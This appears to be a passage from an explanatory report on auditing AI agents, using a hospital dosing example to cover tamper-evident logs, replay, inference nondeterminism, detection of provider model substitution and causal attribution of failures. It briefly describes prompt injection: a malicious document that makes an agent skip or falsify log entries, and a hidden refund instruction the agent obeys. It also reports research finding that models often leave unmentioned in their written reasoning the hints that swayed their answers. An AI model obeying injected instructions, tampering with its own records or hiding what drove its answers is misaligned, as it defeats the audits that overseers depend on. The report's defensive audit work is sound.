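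Finding omissions and false entries requires a second source, as measuring coverage does. The pharmacy's dispensing records could serve as one, but only if they are independent of the agent's log. If the pharmacy's system copies that log, its records will have the same omissions and false entries.

The recorder should be separate from the agent. If the agent writes its own log, its errors carry over into the log, and a fault that stops an action from completing may also stop the entry about it. An attacker who takes control of the agent through a malicious document could make it skip an entry or write a false one before anything is hashed. The recorder should therefore collect evidence where the agent's requests pass to other programs, and the agent should have no access to the signing key.

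NovaFabric goes further and treats the agent's own files as suspect. An agent could plant a link in its record folder that points to a file elsewhere on the machine. The recorder removes such links without following them and notes the removal. Separation among people is also worth having, because three technically separate programs add little protection against a manager who runs the agent, administers the log and holds the key.

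### What an auditor can recover when logs are missing

An auditor may have no log. Staff copy an agent's text into letters and emails that don't show where it came from. When several companies run parts of a system, each may hold only part of the record.

Nian and colleagues tested a partial remedy called implicit execution tracing. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next tokens. The method uses a secret key to bias those choices slightly, with a different pattern for each agent. An auditor who holds the keys can slide a window along the finished text, score each stretch against each pattern, and estimate where one agent stopped writing and another began.

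In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87% of tokens to the right agent and recovered much of the order of the agents' passages. When the researchers removed all agent identities, agent-level accuracy was 21 to 24%, compared with 0 to 4% for the other methods tested. Token-level and agent-level accuracy are different measures, so these figures don't show how far accuracy fell. But a result of 21 to 24% is only good enough to suggest where to look, and a hospital should not discipline anyone based on it.

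The remedy has other limits. Someone must build the signal into the models before the incident, and investigators can use it to identify who wrote a passage but not to restore a lost approval or show whether anyone broke a rule. Nian and colleagues tested accidental damage, such as shuffled boundaries and blanked-out names, and leave open whether the method would work if someone tried to erase the signal. They also offer no way to combine fragments held by several parties into one verdict, which the hospital, its supplier and the pharmacy would need to do.

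### The Post Office Horizon case

The Post Office scandal in the United Kingdom shows what can happen when courts trust a computer's records without testing them. Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Post Office branches, reported shortfalls in the accounts of the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Prosecutors treated the shortfalls as evidence of crime. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon.

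There were 90 such convictions in the 11 years before 1999. The yearly rate then rose about sevenfold, which should have prompted somebody to ask whether sub-postmasters had become less honest or the accounts less reliable. In December 2019 the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete data in branch accounts remotely, without the sub-postmaster knowing. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024.

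A hash chain would have helped with only part of this. If each branch had kept its own copy of the latest hash every evening, a later remote edit to the recorded transactions would have left a mismatch. But where a bug wrote a wrong figure, the chain would still have verified. To expose the error, a sub-postmaster needed an independent record of the day's takings and access to what Fujitsu knew about faults in the system.

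The law made such a challenge harder. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected its output. Parliament repealed that section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, as Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, explained in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Since then, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains, courts have assumed that a computer worked properly unless someone produces evidence that it did not. Defendants therefore had to find a fault in a system whose records belonged to their accusers.

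Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In February 2026, Chakrabarti and other peers proposed restoring section 69, then withdrew the amendment. The following month they proposed and withdrew a milder version, which would have required a court to be satisfied of reliability only when someone could reasonably challenge the computer evidence. According to Hansard, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had left a meeting with the impression that the minister meant to act through court rules instead.

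The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the matter on 1 May. Its *Minutes* (2026) record concern about "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove, in every case involving computer output, that the computer had worked. The committee approved draft changes, but only for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not change the rules on hearsay and computer evidence, and the presumption was still law at that point.

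The committee's worry is reasonable, since criminal cases are full of routine phone records and till receipts that nobody disputes. Arbuthnot had already argued that other countries are stricter and their courts still function. According to the minister, France requires digital evidence to be reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. The March proposal would also have exempted undisputed records. Its weakness is that a defendant needs information to mount a reasonable challenge. If prosecutors charged the hospital's pharmacist on the strength of the agent's log, a valid signature would help show that the log was unaltered, but the pharmacist would still need the version records, the known faults and the raw tool results to argue that it was wrong.

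### Full records and privacy

Logs that provide more evidence also expose more about the people they cover. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop at which 30 experts discussed the risks of AI agents. It describes a paradox in the use of medical agents. An agent must leave an audit trail because its errors could be catastrophic, but the trail may hold intimate facts about patients, and others with access may use it for new purposes. Logs can expose staff too. If a log times every approval so that auditors can check a rule, a manager could also use it to rank pharmacists by speed.

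One answer is layered access, described earlier, which gives each audience a limited view. For example, an investigator might see only the full record of one disputed evening. Jenkins and colleagues suggest a good test of such a design, whether each group can answer the questions it is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal data. The workshop produced research directions but did not test any system, so it did not show that layered access works. Layered access also requires the hospital to record who opens the log.

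A Merkle tree lets an auditor verify a record even when part of it is redacted. The recorder can hash each field of an entry separately and combine the hashes into a tree. The hospital then shows the auditor the dose and the approval time, but supplies only a hash in place of the patient's name. The auditor can still compute the entry's root hash and check it against the published one.

A plain hash does not hide a value that someone can guess. A British NHS number has ten digits, so an ordinary computer can hash every possible number in well under an hour and find the one that matches. The recorder should therefore add a long random string to each field before hashing it, and keep that string as secret as the field.

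Deleting an entry from a chain breaks the links after it. Crosby and Wallach propose a tree that lets the log-keeper delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that no others were deleted. Alternatively, the recorder can encrypt each patient's data with a separate key and compute the chain over the encrypted text. When the hospital has to delete the data, and any legal retention period has passed, it destroys the key. The encrypted text becomes unreadable but stays in place, so the chain still verifies. Destroying the key also makes the data unreadable in old backups, which staff might never find and erase.

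Destroying the encryption key fails to erase a record if anybody has kept a copy of the key or of the decrypted data, and it leaves whatever the recorder stored unencrypted, such as the times of entries. It can also obstruct an investigation. Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues (2009) designed *Vanish*, a system for self-destructing data, to protect old emails and other archived data against "accidental, malicious, and legal attacks", including court demands. A hospital that could destroy a key the day after an injury could keep evidence from investigators in the same way. Someone outside the ward's management should therefore have to agree before a key is destroyed, and any open complaint should block its destruction. Without the key, an auditor can confirm that an entry existed, but nobody can rerun the agent on the same blood test result to see whether it would halve the dose.

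## Running a decision again

If the hospital has kept the key, an investigator can give the agent Tuesday's input again and see whether it still proposes halving the dose. This also tests the log. If the recorded input and model version don't lead to the recorded proposal, the log may be incomplete, or a different model may have been running. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes how software developers use the same reasoning. Building from the same source code with the same tools should produce a bit-for-bit identical program, so a mismatch can expose a compromised build server.

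A mismatch may mean much less with a language model, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. The kind of repeat the investigator attempts therefore matters.

| Kind of repeat | What runs again | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Identical output | The model, on the recorded input | That input and model version can produce the proposal |
| Statistically similar output | The model, many times | The proposal is typical of that model on that input |
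| Replay of a recorded run | The agent's software, with the model's recorded replies | The software turned those replies into the recorded actions |

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes that every agent declare how reproducible it is. "Full" means that repeated runs are identical, "statistical" means that they stay above a set similarity score, and "none" means that there is no guarantee. An agent that declares "none" would lose one level of access to sensitive credentials.

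### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, the same input often gives different answers.

Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Rounding in real models can be similarly coarse. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that BF16, a common 16-bit number format, stores 1.00012 as exactly 1.

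In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that repeated runs of the same request can differ because the batch varies, meaning the group of requests that a server handles together. Many engineers had blamed the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run these models, since a GPU's parallel cores might finish in an unpredictable order and change the sums. That explanation was mostly wrong. When the company's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, they got the same bits every time.

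In a small example from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a GPU with two cores has to add a, b, c and d for each request. When there is only one request, one core computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the GPU adds the two results. When four requests are waiting, each core takes whole requests and adds a, b, c and d in order. The two totals can differ in their last digits, so the number of other people using the server at 18:04 can affect the hospital's answer, although none of their data enters the calculation.

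Such a difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so one changed word can change the rest of the answer.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, an open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". This first split was harmless because both answers are correct, but a split between "50" and "100" milligrams would not be harmless.

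The company fixed this by rewriting the GPU programs to add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Engineers call this property batch invariance. With the new programs, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### What identical answers cost

A fixed order of addition rules out some of the fastest ways to divide the work. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds (about 61% more than normal) with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* soon reported a smaller average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a program for serving models. LMSYS still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

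One user's need for a repeatable answer can slow other users' requests, which the average does not show. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together on SGLang and got 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed an exactly repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower programs, and output fell to 415 tokens a second.

LLM-42 confines the cost to the requests that need it:

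1. The server generates tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. For a request that needs exact repetition, it holds the tokens back and recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, such as 64. The size of this second calculation never changes, so neither does its order of addition.
3. If the two versions agree, the server releases the tokens. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that point and continues from there.

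The second calculation is relatively fast because the server can check many known tokens at once but must generate new ones in sequence. In the 11-request test, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, within 3% of full speed.

More recent measurements vary widely. Zhao and colleagues found in August 2026 that the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another serving program, cut throughput by up to 74% on large models, enough to make a job take almost four times as long. Their system, CoRun, fills the empty places in each batch with dummy entries so that the batch size stays constant while the server generates its answers. It raised throughput by 15 to 324% over vLLM's mode, but it wastes computation when few requests arrive. They also found that LLM-42 was slower than vLLM's mode when every request needed exact repetition. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay on a fixed set of hardware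 and software. Each group tested its own system on different models and workloads, so these figures don't support a single estimate of the slowdown.

Deterministic mode also provides less certainty than its name implies. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores that vLLM and SGLang computed for the next token as they varied the batch size and whether the server processed a prompt in pieces or reused stored work from an earlier request. Three of the four deterministic set-ups matched every time on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches in every category on Gemma 3 4B. A small difference in scores need not change the chosen word, but the mismatches show that the guarantee depends on the model and the settings. Their own server, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons and has machine-checked proofs of its main parts, though it runs on only one GPU. vLLM's documentation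 page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes that program's deterministic mode as a beta version.

The hospital may have a simpler option, which is to run its agent on a dedicated server that handles proposals one at a time. This could work because the agent makes only 200 proposals a day, or about one every seven minutes. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) found that a local model working this way repeated its answers exactly when given a fixed seed (the number that starts the random choices). This would be too inefficient for a company with millions of users, but it could be practical for a hospital.

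### How hardware changes the answer

Batch invariance doesn't help if the investigator uses a different machine. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS), Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

The largest effects came from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on a 2024 mathematics competition. Across the set-ups, the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points for its accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers. The accuracy figure is partly due to the competition having only 30 problems, each worth more than three points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. The accuracy of the two models that didn't write out long reasoning varied by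 less than 2 points on either test. Long reasoning gives a rounding difference more chances to change a word, which is a reason for concern about agents that reason at length before acting.

More precise arithmetic removed almost all of this variation. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers throughout, the 9-point deviation fell to zero. This needs more memory, so they also built a version that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32.

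Higher precision makes flipped words rare but doesn't make the calculations identical. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven test calculations through that mixed version on three generations of GPU, and none gave the same bits on all three. Software libraries use different programs for different chips, and some of the chips' internal arithmetic is undocumented. When Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition and avoided the undocumented circuits, all seven calculations matched. Their method covers the model's largest calculations but not others, such as attention, which can still differ between GPUs.

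A rerun can also produce a different answer for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the model's hidden instructions. When a test ran past midnight, supposedly identical requests contained different text, and answers diverged on up to 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have shown no divergence. An investigator who reruns a decision on a later day could likewise mistake a change in the input for an effect of the hardware.

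### Recording and replaying an agent's run

In the hospital, recording and replaying a run would work as follows:

1. During the original run, a recorder saves every model reply, tool result and approval, along with anything else that could affect the outcome, such as the time on the clock.
2. The investigator starts the same version of the agent's software from the same state, on a machine that cannot change a patient's record.
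3. The software asks for a blood test. The replay program checks that this request matches the recorded one at that point, then returns Monday's result.
4. The software calls the model. The replay program returns the recorded reply, which proposed 50 mg, and the model itself does not run.
5. The software tries to write the new dose, and the investigator compares this action with the log. If any request fails to match, the replay stops and reports where.

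*Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for replaying a decision from a recording. The code and configuration must stay fixed, and the software's own steps must always give the same result from the same state and input. The recording must include every outside response that affects the run. The replay program must also check each request before returning a recorded answer, because otherwise it might return a blood test when the software had requested a dosing table.

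Under these conditions, the outside services don't have to give the same answers again, and the investigator doesn't need the original GPU. The replay can show that the dosing tool rounded 47 mg to 50 mg, or help locate the step that caused an error. Because it reuses the model's old reply, though, it can't show whether the model would propose 50 mg again.

To test the model, the investigator has to run it live while keeping everything else as it was on Tuesday. This time the agent may ask for something that isn't in the recording, such as Tuesday's blood test. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore says that a fixed list of old responses is not enough and that the test needs a rule for unexpected requests. A frozen copy of the patient's record as it stood at 18:02 would work better, since the agent could fetch either blood test. The investigator should restore the copy before each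 run, in case the previous run changed the dose.

Reproducing the live model's output exactly also requires the same model, software and hardware. Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only if the model's parameters, the sampling settings, the hardware, the software and the division of work among GPUs stay the same. Qin and colleagues likewise exclude changes of number format, compiler or hardware platform. Any of these changes can alter the arithmetic, so the hospital would have to record the model's version and either preserve the whole set-up or be able to rebuild it.

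Products use the word "replay" loosely. Seyedkazemi Ardebili states what each of NovaFabric's five replay modes guarantees. Only two of them run anything again. The mode named "exact" only reports whether the record contains a fixed software environment and a seed for every model call. None of the five is guaranteed to reproduce a remote model's reply exactly.

Privacy measures can also prevent an exact rerun. *Chronicle* (2026), a system for testing agents against recorded runs, removes sensitive values before saving a run but keeps the structure its tests need. A hospital that removed a patient's weight in this way could still check the order of the agent's steps, but it couldn't give the model the same input again.

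### When a hosted model changes

Most organisations use large models over the internet, through a provider that controls the parameters, software and hardware. If the provider retires the model before the investigation begins, the investigator can no longer rerun the decision on it. If the provider changes the model but keeps its name, the investigator may unknowingly test a different model. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concludes that rerunning a prompt a month later is "a new experiment".

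*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that routine operations can change what a model's name refers to while the provider believes it is still serving the same model. Results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that moving to different GPUs could be enough to cause such a change. The hospital could use an open model and keep its own copy, or require its supplier to keep each version available for some years. If it does neither, it should rerun a disputed decision within hours of the incident.

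Some providers substitute models, and they can save money by using a smaller or compressed one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that nothing in an ordinary exchange proves which model replied. It cites a finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that didn't statistically fit the published parameters. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow" services, which resell access to well-known models, and found signs that one was selling the small Qwen2.5-7B as GPT-4o-mini. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Qwen scored 42.9% and the real GPT-4o-mini 44.6%, so a buyer who ran only that test would probably not have noticed a substitution. The gap was wider on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, where Qwen scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini 14.4%.

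Researchers have developed better ways to check whether a provider is running the model it claims. *One Token Is Enough* compares the spread of one-token answers to a repeated everyday question with the spread expected from the claimed model. A dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise such a question as a test. *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to detect a provider that swaps models on only some requests. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, which requires access to that model's probabilities. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with false alarms in at most 6.9% of tests on honest services. This is accurate enough to justify questioning a supplier, but not to establish which model answered on a particular occasion.

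Zhou proposes repeating recorded requests on the declared model and comparing the answers. If a substitute model would fail this comparison on a share p of all requests, the chance that it passes n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n checks without a failure, the hospital can say with 99% confidence that p is no higher than 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which is 99% for one check, 37% for ten, 4.5% for 100 and 0.9% for 500. After 100 such checks, a substitute could still behave differently on every request about a premature baby, if those requests are rare enough.

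The calculation assumes that a failed comparison reveals a different model, which is doubtful for models whose own answers vary a lot. Zhou scored the similarity of repeated answers from nine models, and the results ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Zhou suggests a pass mark of 0.10 for prose, but answers from different providers scored 0.114 against each other on average, so a substitute could often pass. Zhou combines four measures of similarity to make the check more robust. Special hardware that certifies which program ran would give stronger evidence, but it isn't available for most hosted models.

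### What 100 reruns can show

A decision can be repeatable and still wrong. Qin and colleagues give the extreme case of a server that returns zero for every calculation, which is deterministic but useless. In the hospital, an agent that always reads Monday's blood test may halve the dose every time. An identical repeat would support the log's record of the evening, but it would not be evidence that the dose was right.

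One repeat is also weak evidence about a system whose answers vary. Suppose the investigator restores the frozen record and runs the agent 100 times at its normal temperature. Differences in wording don't matter here, so the investigator counts only the proposed doses:

| Proposal | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Halve the dose to 50 mg | 62 |
| Keep the dose at 100 mg | 31 |
| Stop the drug | 7 |

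A single rerun would have had about a 62% chance of agreeing with the original proposal, and the investigator might have taken that as confirmation. But across the full set, the agent proposed something other than halving the dose in more than a third of the runs, even though it had the same information each time. This is evidence that the agent had no settled answer for this patient, which the pharmacist could not have seen from one confident proposal. Shah recommends reporting such results with a margin of error, and the method in that paper gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52 to 71% for the agent's underlying rate of proposing 50 mg.

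Some of this disagreement may come from the server. Yuan and colleagues warn that repeated runs mix a model's own uncertainty with rounding noise, and that ignoring the noise may lead people to overestimate the uncertainty. Deterministic modes can separate the two. SGLang lets the user set a seed for each request, so the same input and seed give the same answer even above temperature zero. An investigator can therefore run 100 different seeds on one fixed set-up, so that the remaining variation comes from the model's random choices, and another investigator can check every run.

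The investigator would need to interpret agreement between runs just as carefully. If all 100 runs proposed 50 mg, they might all have relied on the outdated blood test. If the investigator used the same seed each time on a deterministic server, the runs would agree even if the agent had been almost as likely to keep the dose at 100 mg.

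## Finding which step caused an outcome

Rerunning a whole decision shows how often the agent halves the dose, but not which step leads it to do so. The log lists a blood test fetched at 18:02, a database query at 18:03 and a proposal at 18:04, but this order doesn't establish the cause either, because a step can come just before a bad outcome without contributing to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone who labels a failure by reading a finished transcript cannot tell what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it. For example, they mention a list of common agent failures that includes poor checking of results, which the list's compilers also found in many successful runs.

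To find out whether a step caused an outcome, an investigator has to change that step, keep everything before it the same, and see how the outcome differs. This difference is the step's causal effect. In the hospital example, the investigator could replace Monday's blood test with Tuesday's, let the agent continue from there, and compare the doses.

### Guessing the step from the transcript

Many tools skip this experiment and ask a language model to read the transcript and name the step that went wrong. *FALAT* (2026) compares its method with earlier results in which the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, named the exact step in 38.8% of computer-generated failures and 18.9% of hand-crafted ones. FALAT's method, which traces how steps depend on each other, reached 46.0% and 29.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, but *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based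 Agentic Systems* (2026) found no clear improvement as models got larger.

Even a high accuracy score may mean little. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always names the last step. It was right 67 to 96% of the time, depending on the data. The rule did well because most failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped too early, and the convention is to label the point where it stopped as the cause.

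Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to look for a decisive step, meaning the first action after which the correct actions could no longer achieve the goal. They could confirm one in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. So there may be no good answer to which step caused a failure. For example, if the agent never opened Tuesday's blood test, the fault is a step it didn't take, which won't be in the log.

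*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested diagnoses by acting on them. The researchers gave 13 leading models the transcripts of 62 failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office. Each model chose one step and one replacement action. The researchers then restored the simulation to the moment before that step, replaced the action, and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also repeated the agent's original action from the same moment, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help.

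The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, although the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. This improvement is much stronger evidence than agreement with a label, but it shows where somebody could have rescued the run, which may be later than where the trouble began. It also depends on a simulation that the researchers could restore perfectly.

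### A chain of four steps

An investigator who reruns a step must also decide what to do about the random choices in later steps. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows how much depends on this, using an invented chain of four steps. In hospital terms, the agent does the following:

1. It looks up one of two ward codes, which has no effect on anything else.
2. It picks Monday's outdated blood test or Tuesday's current one, with equal probability.
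3. It picks one of two wordings for its note, which also has no effect.
4. It sets the dose. Nine times in ten it follows the blood test, halving the dose after Monday's and keeping it after Tuesday's. One time in ten it does the opposite.

Let a be 1 if the agent used Monday's test and 0 otherwise, and let d be 1 if it halved the dose and 0 otherwise. The harm score is y = ½a + ½d. Using the outdated test counts as harm whatever the dose because, for example, other staff may rely on the agent's choice. In the run under investigation, the agent used Monday's test and halved the dose, so y = 1.

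To measure a step's effect, the investigator has the agent redo that step many times, continues each run to the end, and subtracts the original run's score from the average score of the new runs. The later steps can use new random numbers or reuse those from the original run, which is like replaying a game with the same dice rolls.

| Step redone | Can it affect the score? | Effect with fresh randomness | Effect with fixed randomness |
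|---|---|---|---|
| Ward code | No | −0.50 | 0 |
| Blood test | Yes | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Wording | No | −0.05 | 0 |
| Dose | Yes | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, the irrelevant ward code appears to matter as much as the blood test. After the agent redoes the ward lookup, it picks a blood test again, and half the time it picks Tuesday's. The average score therefore falls from 1 to 0.5, the same drop as when the investigator redoes the blood test. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so more repeats would not separate them. The wording has the same measured effect as the dose for the same reason.

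Fixing the randomness solves this problem. When the agent redoes the ward lookup, it still picks Monday's test and halves the dose, so the lookup's effect is zero. When it redoes the blood test, it switches to Tuesday's half the time, and the dose changes accordingly.

### Why a zero doesn't clear a step

In another run, the agent used Monday's test but happened to do the opposite of what the test suggested, and kept the dose. The score is ½. With the randomness fixed, the agent will do the opposite of what either test suggests. If it switches to Tuesday's test, it halves the dose, and the score is still ½. The blood test's measured effect is therefore zero, although the choice of test determined what other staff saw and what dose the patient got.

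The investigator can uncover this by redoing the blood test while holding the dose at its original value. This isolates the test's direct effect of −0.25, which cancels the +0.25 effect through the dose. On Mahale's chain this happens in one run in ten, and fresh randomness also gives zero on those runs. The cancellation is exact only because the two halves of the score have equal weight, which Mahale chose as the worst case. Exact cancellation should be rare in practice, but partial cancellation could still make an important step look minor.

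A step's measured effect can also be zero because redoing the step never changes its result. Suppose the blood-test tool reads from the midnight copy of the laboratory's data described earlier. Every repeat then fetches Monday's test, and the measured effect is zero however much damage the outdated test did. Mahale describes this kind of zero as "the absence of a measurement". An investigator should report how often repeating the step changed its result. If it never did, the investigator can substitute a different value by hand, in this case Tuesday's result.

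### Different questions, different steps

Shah had already noticed that fresh randomness makes early steps look important. To deal with this, Shah proposed choosing the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero, called the point of commitment. Redoing a step after that point no longer prevents the failure. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to obey, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The decision is the point of commitment because the refund call follows automatically from it.

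Mahale applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of the four-step chain and compared the step it identified with the step that had the largest effect under fixed randomness. Shah's rule identified the dose step every time, because the agent still had a one-in-ten chance of departing from the blood test there. Mahale's measure identified the blood test in 52 runs. The two methods agreed in the other eight, where the blood test's two effects cancelled out.

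Both answers are valid. Shah's rule finds the last moment when the outcome could still have changed, which helps a hospital decide where to put a check. Mahale's measure finds the step whose own choice changed the outcome, which is more useful for deciding what to repair. If an investigator reports only that "the dose step caused the error", readers can't tell which question the investigator was answering.

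Sometimes two steps cause harm only together. For example, the halved dose might reach the patient only if the agent uses Monday's test and the approval screen omits the test's date. Correcting either fault would prevent the harm, so an investigator who tests them one at a time could hold each fully responsible. Shah divides the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a step's contribution over every combination of the other steps. In an invented run where two steps jointly caused the outcome, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the remaining step about zero, compared with an exact total of 0.91. Mahale's measure changes one step at a time and doesn't cover such cases.

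### What a record must hold to support attribution

Mahale uses these calculations to derive 12 things a record needs, grouped into three cumulative levels. The first lets an auditor reconstruct the run, the second lets an investigator redo one step while holding the rest fixed, and the third makes the result usable in a dispute.

| Level | What the record holds | Why attribution needs it |
|---|---|---|
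| 1 | The order of steps, and whose output each step used | The investigator must know what to hold fixed |
| 1 | The type of each step, such as model call or retrieval | Some steps cannot safely be redone |
| 1 | Every input and output, or a hash with the original kept elsewhere | A changed output needs an original to compare with |
| 1 | The rule for scoring the outcome, with no model involved | A model acting as judge would add its own variation |
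| 2 | The key that generated each random choice | Later steps can then reuse the same randomness |
| 2 | The probabilities of the options a model chose between | They keep the changed run as close as possible to the original |
| 2 | The model, software and hardware versions | A rounding difference could otherwise pass for an effect |
| 2 | Whether each tool is safe to run again | A test must not change a real patient's dose |
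| 2 | The outside data each tool read, and when | The changed run must start from the same facts |
| 3 | The whole run, for as long as the system's documentation | Logs may otherwise expire before a dispute begins |
| 3 | One party responsible for the run, or a shared identifier and a list of who holds what | Several companies may each hold a fragment |
| 3 | The direction of each effect, and how often a calculation failed | Opposing effects can produce nonsense, such as a step that passes on 133% of its influence |

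Mahale believes that most monitoring products already reach the first level. The second level matters most for attribution. Its random keys are the most urgent because they cost nothing if engineers plan for them, but engineers can't add them later. The probabilities are the most expensive item, and attribution is still possible without them but less precise. Mahale estimated these costs by reasoning rather than measurement, since no provider has yet tried to meet the specification.

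Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how easily a record can omit the randomness in a run. They took snapshots of 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and restored each snapshot several times. The restored copies always matched each other, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the snapshots left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers recorded it, all 24 matched the live run. An engineer who compared only the copies would have wrongly concluded that the replay was exact.

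A hospital that uses a hosted model usually cannot record the random keys, because the provider generates them. It could still use the placebo from Canale and Soulis, and compare many runs from a changed step with many from the original step. Both sets use fresh randomness, so its effect averages out. On the four-step chain, changing the ward code or the wording would not change the average score, replacing Monday's test with Tuesday's would lower it by 0.90, and keeping the dose would lower it by 0.50. This comparison shows the outdated test's average effect, but not what would have happened on that Tuesday evening.

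All of Mahale's numbers come from invented chains. Mahale also designed an experiment on a live system in a regulated field to test whether the data that monitoring tools display, such as how long a step took or how much text it produced, can identify the steps that caused a decision. No such system was available, so Mahale published the plan without running it, and the question is still open.

### Does the written reasoning mention what mattered?

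Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit what an investigator is looking for, the cause of the answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions twice, once with a hint towards a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint's influence in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did 39% of the time.

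Young (2026) repeated the experiment in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model, with little relation to model size. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but 35.5% of hints presented as the model's own previous answer.

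These rates are imprecise. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the judge was more lenient. Across all 12 models, the rate was 69.7% with one automated judge and 82.6% with another method. A simpler keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. An organisation that keeps only the final answer would lose most of these admissions.

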